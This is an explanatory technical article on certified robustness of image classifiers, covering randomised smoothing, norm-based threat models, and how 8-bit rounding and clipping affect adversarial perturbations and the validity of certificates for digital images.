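# Certified robustness for real-valued signals and for digital images

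## What does a robustness certificate promise, and for what kind of image?

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label, such as "frog" or "truck", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label through a long chain of simple numerical steps and return the label with the highest score. The input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a small change to those numbers can change the label. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to do this, usually one too slight for a person to notice. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

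A robustness certificate is a proof, for one image and one classifier, that no perturbation in a stated set changes the predicted label. The threat model defines this set by specifying what an attacker may change and by how much. A certificate's value depends on which perturbations the set contains, so the first step is to choose how to measure a perturbation.

### Measuring a perturbation

Take a picture of three grey pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. A perturbation adds 3 to the first pixel, subtracts 4 from the second and leaves the third alone. There are three common ways to give this change a single size, and mathematicians call them norms:

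- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest change: 4.

The choice of norm affects which perturbations a proof covers. A second perturbation that adds 4 to all three pixels also has an ℓ∞ norm of 4, but its ℓ2 norm is about 6.9. A proof for every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 4 covers both, while a proof for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most 5 covers only the first. A proof's certified radius is the largest perturbation size, in a stated norm, up to which it holds. The region it covers around the image is a "ball" in that norm.

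Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which turns the ℓ2 norm of 5 above into about 0.02. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on this scale allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 80 levels in each of ten pixels, 25 in each of a hundred, or 8 in each of a thousand.

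Some changes fit none of these norms well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks harmless but alters nearly every number in the list, so the norm of the change can be very large. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certificates and actual security, that norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. For these, it makes more sense to define the set by a parameter of the transformation, for example all rotations of up to ten degrees.

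### Certificates and failed attacks

The easier way to judge robustness is to attack the classifier. A tester runs a search procedure, typically a variant of the gradient descent used to train the network, to look for a perturbation of the allowed size that changes the label. If the search finds one, the classifier is not robust at that image. If it finds none, the tester can report only that this particular attack failed, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked good on such evidence. A certificate covers every perturbation in its set, including those that no existing attack would find.

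A missing certificate is only weak evidence that a harmful perturbation exists. Exact methods can settle the question, but for common types of network the problem is NP-complete, and Brau and colleagues conclude that this rules out near-real-time use on networks of interesting size. Most practical methods are therefore conservative. They either prove that no harmful perturbation exists or give no certificate, and they sometimes give no certificate for images that have no harmful perturbation.

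A certificate establishes only that the label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that votes for the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the image. It receives a certificate everywhere but is useless. They also point out that an image an attacker has already altered may lie well inside the region of the wrong class, and then it receives a certificate for the wrong label. A certificate on an incoming image therefore does not rule out tampering, but it does show that tampering within the certified set cannot have changed the label.

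Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies for a stated set of perturbations. Computing it requires the true labels, so it can't be measured on the unlabeled images a deployed system receives.

### Gaussian randomised smoothing

The most widely used certificates for large classifiers come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image instead of the image itself. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels the copies. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to assign to a random copy. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues later proved the best possible radius for smoothing with Gaussian noise. Their procedure for one image is as follows.

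1. Make a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments. To each colour value of each copy, add an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the copies through the base classifier and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top class.
3. Make a much larger second batch, 100,000 copies, and count how many of them the base classifier assigns to that class.
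4. From the count, compute a lower bound p_A on the true probability of the top class. If p_A is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise return the class together with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The fourth step needs a lower bound because nobody can compute the exact probability that a neural network assigns a noisy copy to a given class, and the vote only estimates it from a sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard tool from 1934, is the smallest true probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would still occur with probability α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, so the bound comes out too high in at most one run in a thousand. If 90,300 of 100,000 copies go to the top class, the raw share is 0.903 and the bound is about 0.900. With only 1,000 copies and the same share, the bound would drop to about 0.87.

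In the radius formula, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p_A = 0.9 that point is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 82 in 8-bit levels. The smoothed classifier would still return the same label if an attacker changed a single colour value by 81 levels, a hundred values by 8 levels each, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by one level each.

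The proof uses a worst-case argument. Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that the base classifier assigns at least a share p_A of the original cloud to the top class. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, the top-class share after the move is smallest for a classifier that splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of δ. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.2 lowers the guaranteed share from 0.9 to about 0.68. The guaranteed share reaches one half at size 0.32, and beyond that another class could win.

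This argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may be arbitrarily large and irregular. It is also tight, meaning that the vote shares alone certify exactly the perturbations in the ℓ2 ball of radius R. For every perturbation outside the ball, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer changes.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A is slightly below 1, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. This is why certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero in the results that Cohen and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent; at radius 0 it is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

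| Noise σ | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on clean images, because the base classifier has to recognise noisier images. On ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, the best smoothed classifier for radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at that radius and an accuracy of 67 per cent on clean images.

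Certification by smoothing is slow, and its guarantee is probabilistic. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, while prediction alone, with 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds for ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing deterministic method, objects that even an error rate below 0.1 per cent is too high where a guarantee has to be absolute. Choosing a smaller α lowers the error rate but requires drawing more copies or accepting smaller radii.

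Two other large families of certificates are Lipschitz methods and bound propagation. Lipschitz methods build a network whose scores provably change by at most a known constant L times the change in the input. Brau and colleagues show that the gap between the two highest scores, divided by √2·L, is then a certified ℓ2 radius. Bound propagation carries the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer, as intervals or similar shapes, and checks that no other class can get the highest score. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for ℓ2 perturbations.

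### The digital image and the two settings

In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, an image is a vector of real numbers, and any value is allowed, including 0.5012345 and −0.3. Gaussian noise pushes many values in the noisy copies below 0 or above 1. This is harmless because the copies exist only inside the defender's program and the base classifier accepts them.

An image file is a much poorer object. It usually has a bit depth of 8, meaning that eight bits store each colour value of each pixel, which leaves 256 levels from 0 to 255. After division by 255 the levels lie 1/255 apart, or about 0.004. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, accordingly write a digital image as a point on the grid {0, 1/255, …, 1}^d, where d is the number of colour values, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. (Their own subject is the far finer rounding inside the computer's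 arithmetic, which can invalidate smoothing certificates for reasons of its own.)

Saving an altered image puts its values back on this grid. Quantisation rounds each value to the nearest level, so 0.5012345, which corresponds to 127.81 on the 0–255 scale, becomes 128. Clipping replaces a value outside the range with the nearest endpoint, so −0.3 becomes 0. Both operations discard information, so the classifier receives a slightly different image from the one the attacker computed.

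Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, named two settings, idealised and realistic. In the idealised setting, the perturbation acts on real-valued inputs and the result goes straight into the classifier, without rounding or clipping. In the realistic setting, the perturbed input must be a valid digital image, with limited bit depth and pixel values within fixed bounds. They drew the distinction while working on gamma correction, a brightness adjustment that raises every pixel value to a power. For this transformation, certified accuracy was considerably lower in the realistic setting.

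They take the second setting seriously because an attacker can rarely alter the original signal, which is the light that fell on the sensor or the sound that reached the microphone. The attacker usually has only a digital record, such as an image file, so whatever the attacker produces will also be a digital record. This argument is persuasive for an attacker who edits a picture and uploads it. It is less persuasive for one who paints over a road sign before it is photographed, or who has enough access to the software to give the network real-valued inputs directly. The two settings are best understood as describing different attackers, and the one with the image file is probably the most common.

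Most of the literature uses the idealised setting, as Muravev and Petiushko themselves did for most of their experiments. Much research on attacks falls between the idealised and digital settings. In the usual formulation, as Cullen and colleagues give it, the attacker can choose any point with coordinates between 0 and 1, which keeps pixel values within their bounds but ignores the bit depth.

A robustness proof for real-valued signals may not hold for digital images. Every digital image is also a vector of real numbers, and an attacker limited to digital images has fewer vectors to choose from, which helps the defender. But in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) extended smoothing from added noise to rotations and translations, and found that rounding and resampling pixels break a condition on which their basic proof depends.

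## How much does saving an image in a few bits change a perturbation?

Rounding a colour value to 8 bits changes it by at most half a level, which is too small to notice. But a photograph has thousands of colour values, and the ℓ2 norm of the rounding error is the square root of the sum of all their squared errors. For large images, this norm is comparable to the size of the perturbations that certificates cover.

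### The size of the rounding error

A bit depth of b gives 2^b levels, which lie 1/(2^b − 1) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding moves a value by at most half that distance. If all d colour values of an image move by this maximum, the ℓ2 norm of the rounding error is

√d / (2(2^b − 1)),

which is √d/(2·255) at 8 bits. This is a worst case, in which every value falls exactly halfway between two levels. For a typical figure, suppose that each error is equally likely to lie anywhere between minus half a level and plus half a level. The average squared error is then 1/12 of a squared level, and the d squared errors add up to about d/12. The typical ℓ2 norm is therefore

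√(d/12) / (2^b − 1).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so √(d/12) is exactly 16 levels, or 16/255 ≈ 0.063. ImageNet classifiers commonly take 224 × 224 inputs, which have 150,528 colour values, so √(d/12) is 112 levels, or about 0.44. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the norm is only about 0.13 levels for both image sizes.

| Bit depth | CIFAR-10, largest | CIFAR-10, typical | 224 × 224, largest | 224 × 224, typical |
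|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.0068 | 0.0039 | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| 16 | 0.00042 | 0.00024 | 0.0030 | 0.0017 |

The certified radius of 0.32 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example is about five times the typical 8-bit rounding error. On ImageNet, the radius of 0.5 from Cohen and colleagues' results is barely larger than the typical error of 0.44. In the ℓ∞ norm, the 8-bit rounding error is at most 1/510, or about 0.002, for images of any size.

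These figures hold for one save. If an image is saved between two gamma corrections, the discrepancy can be larger, because the second correction can increase the rounding error from that save.

The typical figure also assumes that the perturbation is strong enough to scatter the values evenly between the levels. The original photograph already lies on the grid, so a perturbation that moves every value by less than half a level disappears on saving. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, worked out the effect for perturbations in a random direction. Rounding adds the expected d/12 to the squared norm of a strong perturbation but shrinks a weak one, with the changeover at a root-mean-square change of about 0.28 levels per colour value.

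Below that point, the share of the perturbation lost to rounding rises quickly. At a root-mean-square change of 0.2 levels, only about 1.2 per cent of the colour values cross the halfway mark and change by a full level, and the rest return to their original values. At 0.1 levels, an ℓ2 norm of 0.15 for a 224 × 224 image, probably none of the 150,528 values change.

### What clipping removes

Clipping affects only values that a perturbation pushes outside the range. For example, adding a perturbation of −6.4, +3.3 and +9.2 levels to three grey pixels with brightness 2, 130 and 250 gives −4.4, 133.3 and 259.2. In an 8-bit image, clipping changes the first value to 0 and the third to 255, and leaves the second unchanged.

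| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | ℓ2 size of the change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 130 | 250 | 0 |
| Altered, real-valued | −4.4 | 133.3 | 259.2 | 11.7 |
| After clipping | 0 | 133.3 | 255 | 6.3 |
| After rounding | 0 | 133 | 255 | 6.2 |

Clipping removes nearly half of the perturbation here, and rounding has little effect. Rounding can enlarge a perturbation, for instance from +3.6 to +4, but clipping cannot, because the original value is inside the range and the clipped value lies between it and the value the attacker wanted.

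The loss from clipping has no fixed limit, unlike the loss from rounding, which is at most half a level. Brightening a pixel of 250 by 100 levels loses 95 of them. Clipping also merges distinct values. Pixels of 240 and 250, each brightened by 20 levels, both become 255, and darkening them later cannot restore the difference.

### Attacks that fail once the image is saved

An attacker who submits an image file needs a perturbation that survives both operations. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) measured how often published methods produced one. They ran 20 tools with default settings, converted each successful result to an integer image and classified it again. They used MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, and 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. Four standard networks all labelled these photographs correctly.

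The table shows nine of the attacks. Some need the network's internal parameters, and others need only its outputs. The last column is the share of successful results that failed when saved as integer images.

| Attack | Needs | Data and network | Success in real numbers | Success as integer image | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W (ℓ2) | internals | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
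| Bandits | outputs | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 94% | 11% | 88% |
| DeepFool | internals | ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| DBA | outputs | ImageNet, VGG-19 | 100% | 28% | 72% |
| NES-PGD | outputs | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| L-BFGS | internals | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| GenAttack | outputs | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| FGSM | internals | MNIST, LeNet-1 | 98.61% | 98.58% | 0.03% |
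| BIM | internals | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some of their success, and eight lost more than half. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are not a fair ranking of the tools, because the data, networks and settings differ. They aimed for a chosen wrong label whenever a tool allowed it. They counted such an attack as a failure if the saved image got any other label, so some of the failures may still be misclassifications.

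Step size explains part of the pattern. BIM loses nothing because it moves each colour value by whole levels. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every colour value by the same amount, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's error. Its default step here was 0.3, or 76.5 levels, and its small loss from rounding disappeared when the testers changed the step to 76 levels. Rounding would erase any FGSM step smaller than half a level and enlarge any step between half a level and one level to a full level.

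The loss also depends on where the attack stops. C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so they end just past the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the highest score. A slight change in the wrong direction then restores the original label. Bu and colleagues ran BIM from Foolbox, a toolkit whose default settings add a search for the exact point at which the label flips. The share lost rose from 0 to 90 per cent when they switched that search on.

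A large perturbation can fail for the same reason. Bonnet and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 network that its developers had retrained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The perturbations needed to fool it were visible, with a root-mean-square change of about 7 levels for a photograph of a street sign and 10 for one of a baseball. Plain rounding still restored both labels, although the rounding error was only about 0.3 levels.

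The same difficulty affects exact verifiers, which either prove that an image is robust or return a perturbation that changes its label. One such program, MIPVerify, returned perturbations for 42 of 100 MNIST digits, but none of them changed the label when the image was stored as integers. A verifier that works with real numbers can therefore fail to certify an image even when no digital perturbation of the allowed size would change its label.

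### Attackers who plan for rounding

The failure rates of 2019 are best treated as historical, because they describe tools whose designers had mostly ignored the file format. Bonnet and colleagues found that 88 per cent of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer-vision conferences that year proposed attacks whose output was not a digital image.

Attackers can reduce the effect of rounding in several ways. They can round during the search instead of at the end. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) showed that an iterative attack does much better if it rounds often, because later steps can compensate for the rounding, and better still if it adapts each step to the rounding that will follow. Attackers can also search only among integer images. Bu and colleagues built such an attack, which needs only the class probabilities and succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time on both MNIST and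 ImageNet.

Bonnet and colleagues showed that even a finished real-valued attack can usually be rescued by rounding it more carefully. For each colour value, their method considers only the level just above and the level just below. Let u be the change that the attack wants, q the rounding error of a candidate, and g the rate at which the true class gains on its rival as the colour value rises. The method picks the candidate with the smaller value of

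(u + q)² + λgq.

The first term keeps the final change small, the second favors rounding in the direction that harms the true class, and λ sets the balance between them. With u = 0.3, ordinary rounding would always restore the original value. The new rule rounds up to a full level whenever λg is −1 or lower, because raising the value then harms the true class enough to justify the extra change. A search then finds the smallest λ for which the network still misclassifies the saved image. This search took at most 18 runs of the network per ImageNet picture.

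In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against ResNet-18, plain rounding ruined all four attacks. Careful rounding brought them back almost to their real-valued success at the same perturbation size, and improved FGSM. It added no distortion. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) extended the approach to JPEG files and concluded that having to produce a valid image "is not a hard constraint".

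More recent evidence suggests that a defender would need a far coarser grid than 8 bits to disrupt attacks. In examples from *Dithering Defense* (2026), a study of defences that coarsen pixels, perturbations stayed intact at 20 levels per channel and still sometimes fooled the model at 6. A certificate for digital images therefore cannot treat rounding as protection and has to cover every digital image in its set, including those an attacker rounded carefully.

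### How many levels does a classifier need?

Rounding can undo an optimised attack without changing the label of an ordinary photograph. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, explain why with a model in which the decision boundary near the photograph is roughly flat. An adversarial perturbation changes all d colour values in ways that move the image towards the boundary, so their effects add up in proportion to d. Rounding errors move the image both towards and away from the boundary and mostly cancel, leaving a total proportional to √d. Random errors must therefore be about √d times larger than adversarial ones to change the label.

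Let r be the ℓ∞ norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, measured in levels from 0 to 255. The estimated widest spacing Δ between levels that the classifier tolerates is

Δ = (2ζ₀/√π) · √d · r,

and the number of levels it needs is 255/Δ. The constant ζ₀ is about 0.72, a value that they fitted by experiment for a 1.5 per cent chance of a changed label. For a 224 × 224 colour image the formula gives Δ ≈ 315r. If an adversarial perturbation of only 0.1 levels per colour value is enough to change the label, the classifier still tolerates levels about 32 apart. That leaves roughly 8 levels, or 3 bits.

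Franceschi and colleagues compared this prediction with the behaviour of the VGG-19 network on 8,000 ImageNet photographs and found it a good approximation. Most photographs kept their label at around 3 bits. Their procedure degraded the image less than plain rounding would, because it chose the levels to suit the picture and used dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels so that the picture looks better. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent of the classifier, so it holds when a camera saves a photograph but not when an attacker chooses whether to round each value up or down.

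### Does bit depth limit how robust a classifier can be?

So far the classifier has been fixed. We can also ask whether any classifier could resist perturbations of a given size. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves upper limits on robustness, one of which depends on the bit depth. That limit uses the following terms.

- The image space contains every possible image of n × n pixels with h channels and b bits per colour value. The values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and there are 2^(n²hb) such images.
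- A class is the set of all images to which the classifier gives the same label.
- A class is "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all images.
- An image is robust to ℓp perturbations of size s if every digital image within that distance has the same label.
- A class is r-robust if it is not empty and at least a share r of its images are robust.

The theorem is that for every classifier, every p ≥ 2 and every c > 0, no interesting class is 2e^(−c²/2)-robust to ℓp perturbations of size

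(c + 2n√h/2^b)^(2/p).

The number c can be chosen freely. A larger c makes the perturbation larger and reduces the share of images that can be robust to it. For p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the perturbation size is c plus a term that depends on the bit depth. With 8 bits and three channels, that term is 0.43 for CIFAR-10 images and 3.03 for 224 × 224 images.

When c is 3, the share 2e^(−c²/2) is about 0.022, so in any interesting class of CIFAR-10-sized images, fewer than about 2.2 per cent can be robust to ℓ2 perturbations of size 3.43. For 224 × 224 images the size is 6.03, which corresponds to a change of about 4 levels in every colour value. This is tiny compared with the distance between two random images of that size, which is about 158. The theorem rules nothing out unless c is above about 1.18, because the share is otherwise 1 or more. For CIFAR-10, that value of c corresponds to a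 perturbation size of about 1.6, which is larger than the radii that smoothing usually certifies.

The proof first extends the classifier to real-valued images, roughly by giving each one the label of its nearest digital neighbour. In a space with so many dimensions, almost all of any set that fills at most half the space lies within a constant distance of the set's edge. One can therefore start from a digital image, move to a random real-valued image nearby, cross into another class within a constant distance, and return to a digital image. The constant c covers the crossing, and the bit-depth term, 2√d/2^b, covers the moves from and back to digital images. At 8 bits, this term is about four times the largest rounding error.

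Each extra bit halves the term. For 224 × 224 images, it falls to 0.76 at 10 bits, 0.19 at 12 and 0.01 at 16. As the term shrinks, the upper limit on ℓ2 robustness approaches c for images of any size, so a finer grid lowers that limit.

A simple classifier that Dai and Gifford use elsewhere in their argument helps show why. It adds up all the colour values of an image and gives one label if the total is below half of its maximum and another otherwise. In a typical 224 × 224 image of random 8-bit static, the total is about 76 units from the threshold, where one unit takes a colour value from 0 to 1. An attacker working in real numbers can spread the change evenly, moving each colour value by 0.13 levels, for an ℓ2 norm of 0.20. On the 8-bit grid, no value can move by less than a full level, so the attacker has to move about 19,000 values by one level each, and the norm rises to 0.55. The norm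 is 0.27 at 10 bits and exceeds 11 at one bit per colour value.

A higher ceiling does not make any particular classifier robust. The theorem also implies little about photographs, because it counts all possible images equally and almost all of them look like static. There are 256^3,072 possible images of CIFAR-10 size, a number with about 7,400 digits, while the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Most of the possible images that a network labels "frog" are coloured noise, and these are the images the theorem shows to be fragile.

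Dai and Gifford apply the result to human vision. They imagine a person who labels every meaningful picture and leaves static unlabelled. If at least half of all images remain unlabelled, the labelled ones form an interesting class, so a small perturbation can make most of them meaningless. This is probably not true of photographs. When every possible image counts equally, most of the pictures a person could label are presumably faint shapes in static, which a small change can erase. The theorem is therefore consistent with a classifier that is certified at an ℓ2 radius of 10 on every photograph ever taken, and also with one that is fragile on all of them.

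## Do certificates against small additive perturbations still hold for digital images?

An additive perturbation is a list of numbers, one for each colour value, that the attacker adds to the image. Certificates against such perturbations still hold unchanged for digital images, as long as the attacker starts from the stored image and the defender's arithmetic is exact.

Suppose a proof shows that every real-valued vector within distance R of a stored image x gets the same label as x. The valid digital images within that distance are among those vectors, so they get the same label too. This holds for any norm and any method of proof, and however the attacker made the file, whether by careful rounding, by a search among integer images or by hand.

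Whether a certificate applies depends on the distance between the original and saved image files, which can differ from the distance the attacker aimed for. Suppose a 224 × 224 image has a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and an attacker computes a real-valued perturbation of norm 0.95. Rounding typically raises the norm to about 1.05, so the certificate is still true but does not cover the saved image.

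If anything, the proof is conservative for digital images, because R must also exclude harmful perturbations that no image file can store. The difference can be large at small radii. Lipschitz networks are often tested at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Stored values change by whole levels of 1/255, so an attacker limited to digital images can change at most 36² = 1,296 values within that radius. That is 42 per cent of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.9 per cent of those in a 224 × 224 image. An attacker working in real numbers can change every value at once, by 0.65 levels in the CIFAR-10 image and 0.09 levels in the larger one. Published certified accuracies are therefore lower bounds on the same classifiers' accuracy against digital attackers, and a proof that uses the pixel grid might establish higher bounds.

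### Rounding the noisy copies

In the smoothing theorem, the noisy copies can take any real value, but software may clip or round them before classifying them. *RRISE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating certified radii, clips every noisy copy to the range from 0 to 1 in its experiments. With σ = 0.25, clipping changes a black colour value in half of the copies and a mid-grey one in about 5 per cent.

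The certificate still holds because smoothing assumes nothing about the base classifier. Let f be the base classifier and Q the clipping or rounding step. The program counts the votes f(Q(x + noise)). The composition f′(z) = f(Q(z)) is also a base classifier, and it accepts any real-valued z. The program is therefore counting the votes of f′ on copies of x with Gaussian noise added, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) follows as before. Voráček and Hein state the theorem for a base classifier that may be random, so Q could include random dithering.

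Researchers already rely on this argument for a much larger change than rounding to 8 bits. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use smoothed classifiers that pass each noisy copy through a denoiser, a separate network that tries to remove the noise. Their ImageNet denoiser has 552 million parameters and can alter any part of the picture, but the certificate remains valid because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier. With σ = 0.25, rounding adds only about 0.002 per cent to the variance of the noise, so it should hardly affect the vote.

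The argument does require that Q take the finished noisy copy as its only input. If the program redrew the noise until every value fell inside the pixel range, the distribution of the noise would depend on the image, and the proof would no longer apply. Voráček and Hein also point out that the base classifier's answer must not depend on earlier calls, which rules out a dithering routine that carries its rounding error from one copy to the next.

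### Changes made before the image is stored

The subset argument compares two stored images, so it does not directly cover an attacker who can alter the signal before it is saved as a file. The file then contains rounding errors, and the unrounded signal is not kept.

Let s be the unaltered signal, with one real number for each colour value, and let s + δ be the altered one. The recorder clips each value to the allowed range and then rounds it, which turns s into the stored image x and s + δ into x′. A certificate of radius R at x covers the change if x′ lies within R of x, so we need to bound the distance between them.

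Clipping never enlarges the difference between two values. The difference stays the same if both values lie inside the range, and becomes zero if both lie beyond the same end. In every other case, at least one value moves towards the other without passing it. In the terms Brau and colleagues use for networks, clipping has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so putting it before another step does not increase that step's sensitivity.

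Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. The values 127.49 and 127.51 differ by 0.02 levels, but they become 127 and 128. Each of the two values moves by at most half a level, so rounding can add at most one level to their difference. If this happens to all d values, the added differences have an ℓ2 norm of √d levels, or √d/255 on the 0–1 scale. By the triangle inequality,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √d/255.

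A certificate of radius R at the stored image therefore guarantees a radius of

r = R − √d/255

for the signal. The deduction is 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and 1.52 for 224 × 224 inputs. It is twice the largest rounding error of a single 8-bit image, because both images are rounded. If R is smaller than the deduction, nothing is left for the signal. At 12 bits the deductions would be only 0.014 and 0.095.

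Rounding need not weaken an ℓ∞ certificate. If the recorder always rounds halves in the same direction, two signal values that differ by at most k levels, where k is a whole number, are stored at most k levels apart. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 at the stored image therefore guarantees the full 8/255 for the signal. An ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ guarantee, because changing each of the d values by at most k levels produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most k√d/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that converting Gaussian smoothing certificates this way gives state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every signal change of up to two levels per value, even after rounding. For a 224 × 224 image, covering even one level per value requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

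### Typical and worst-case losses

Most signals lose far less than the full deduction. Suppose the original values fall at random between the levels, and the attacker changes one of them by k + f levels, where k is a whole number and f a fraction. The stored change is k levels with probability 1 − f and k + 1 levels with probability f. On average, its square exceeds the square of the original change by f(1 − f), which is at most 1/4. Over an image with d values, rounding therefore increases the expected squared norm of the perturbation by at most d/4 squared levels.

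| Signal | Norm of the change to the signal | Typical norm once stored | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 224 × 224 | 1.0 | 1.00 to 1.26 | 2.52 |

This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't know where the values lie between the levels. An attacker who does know can push each value just past the nearest halfway mark, which is never more than half a level away. In a typical 224 × 224 signal, a change of norm 0.44 is then enough to alter every stored value by one level, which is a stored change of norm 1.52. The attacker can also alter only the values within 0.1 levels of a halfway mark, about a fifth of the total. A signal change of norm 0.04 then becomes a stored change of norm 0.68, which is 17 times as large.

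Few physical attackers could be this precise. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign probably cannot control the light on a sensor to a tenth of a level, and the sensor's own noise would blur the effect. A program that changes the values just before they are saved could do it easily. The stored image does not record where the signal lay between levels, so the defender cannot tell these cases apart, and a certificate has to assume the worst case. If the defender assumes the positions are random, the deduction can be smaller, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability over signals.

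Smoothing would avoid the deduction if the defender could add the Gaussian noise before the recorder rounds the signal, because the rounding would then count as part of the base classifier. In the usual procedure, the defender adds the noise after the rounding.

### The deduction and current certified accuracies

Whether a deduction of 0.22 or 1.52 matters depends on the radii that classifiers reach. The table gives the highest ℓ2 certified accuracies at selected radii from several 2025 and 2026 papers. It draws on the work of Hedayatnia and colleagues, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), and *LipNeXt*, whose certificates are deterministic. The last column applies the worst-case deduction and assumes 224 × 224 inputs for ImageNet.

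| Data | Radius R at the stored image | Certified accuracy | Source | Radius r for the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | *LipNeXt* | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 69.6% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 68.6% | *LipNeXt* | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.8% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 54.6% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.53 |
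| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 6.7% | Sun and colleagues | 1.78 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | none |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | none |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 56% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | none |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 40% | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.48 |
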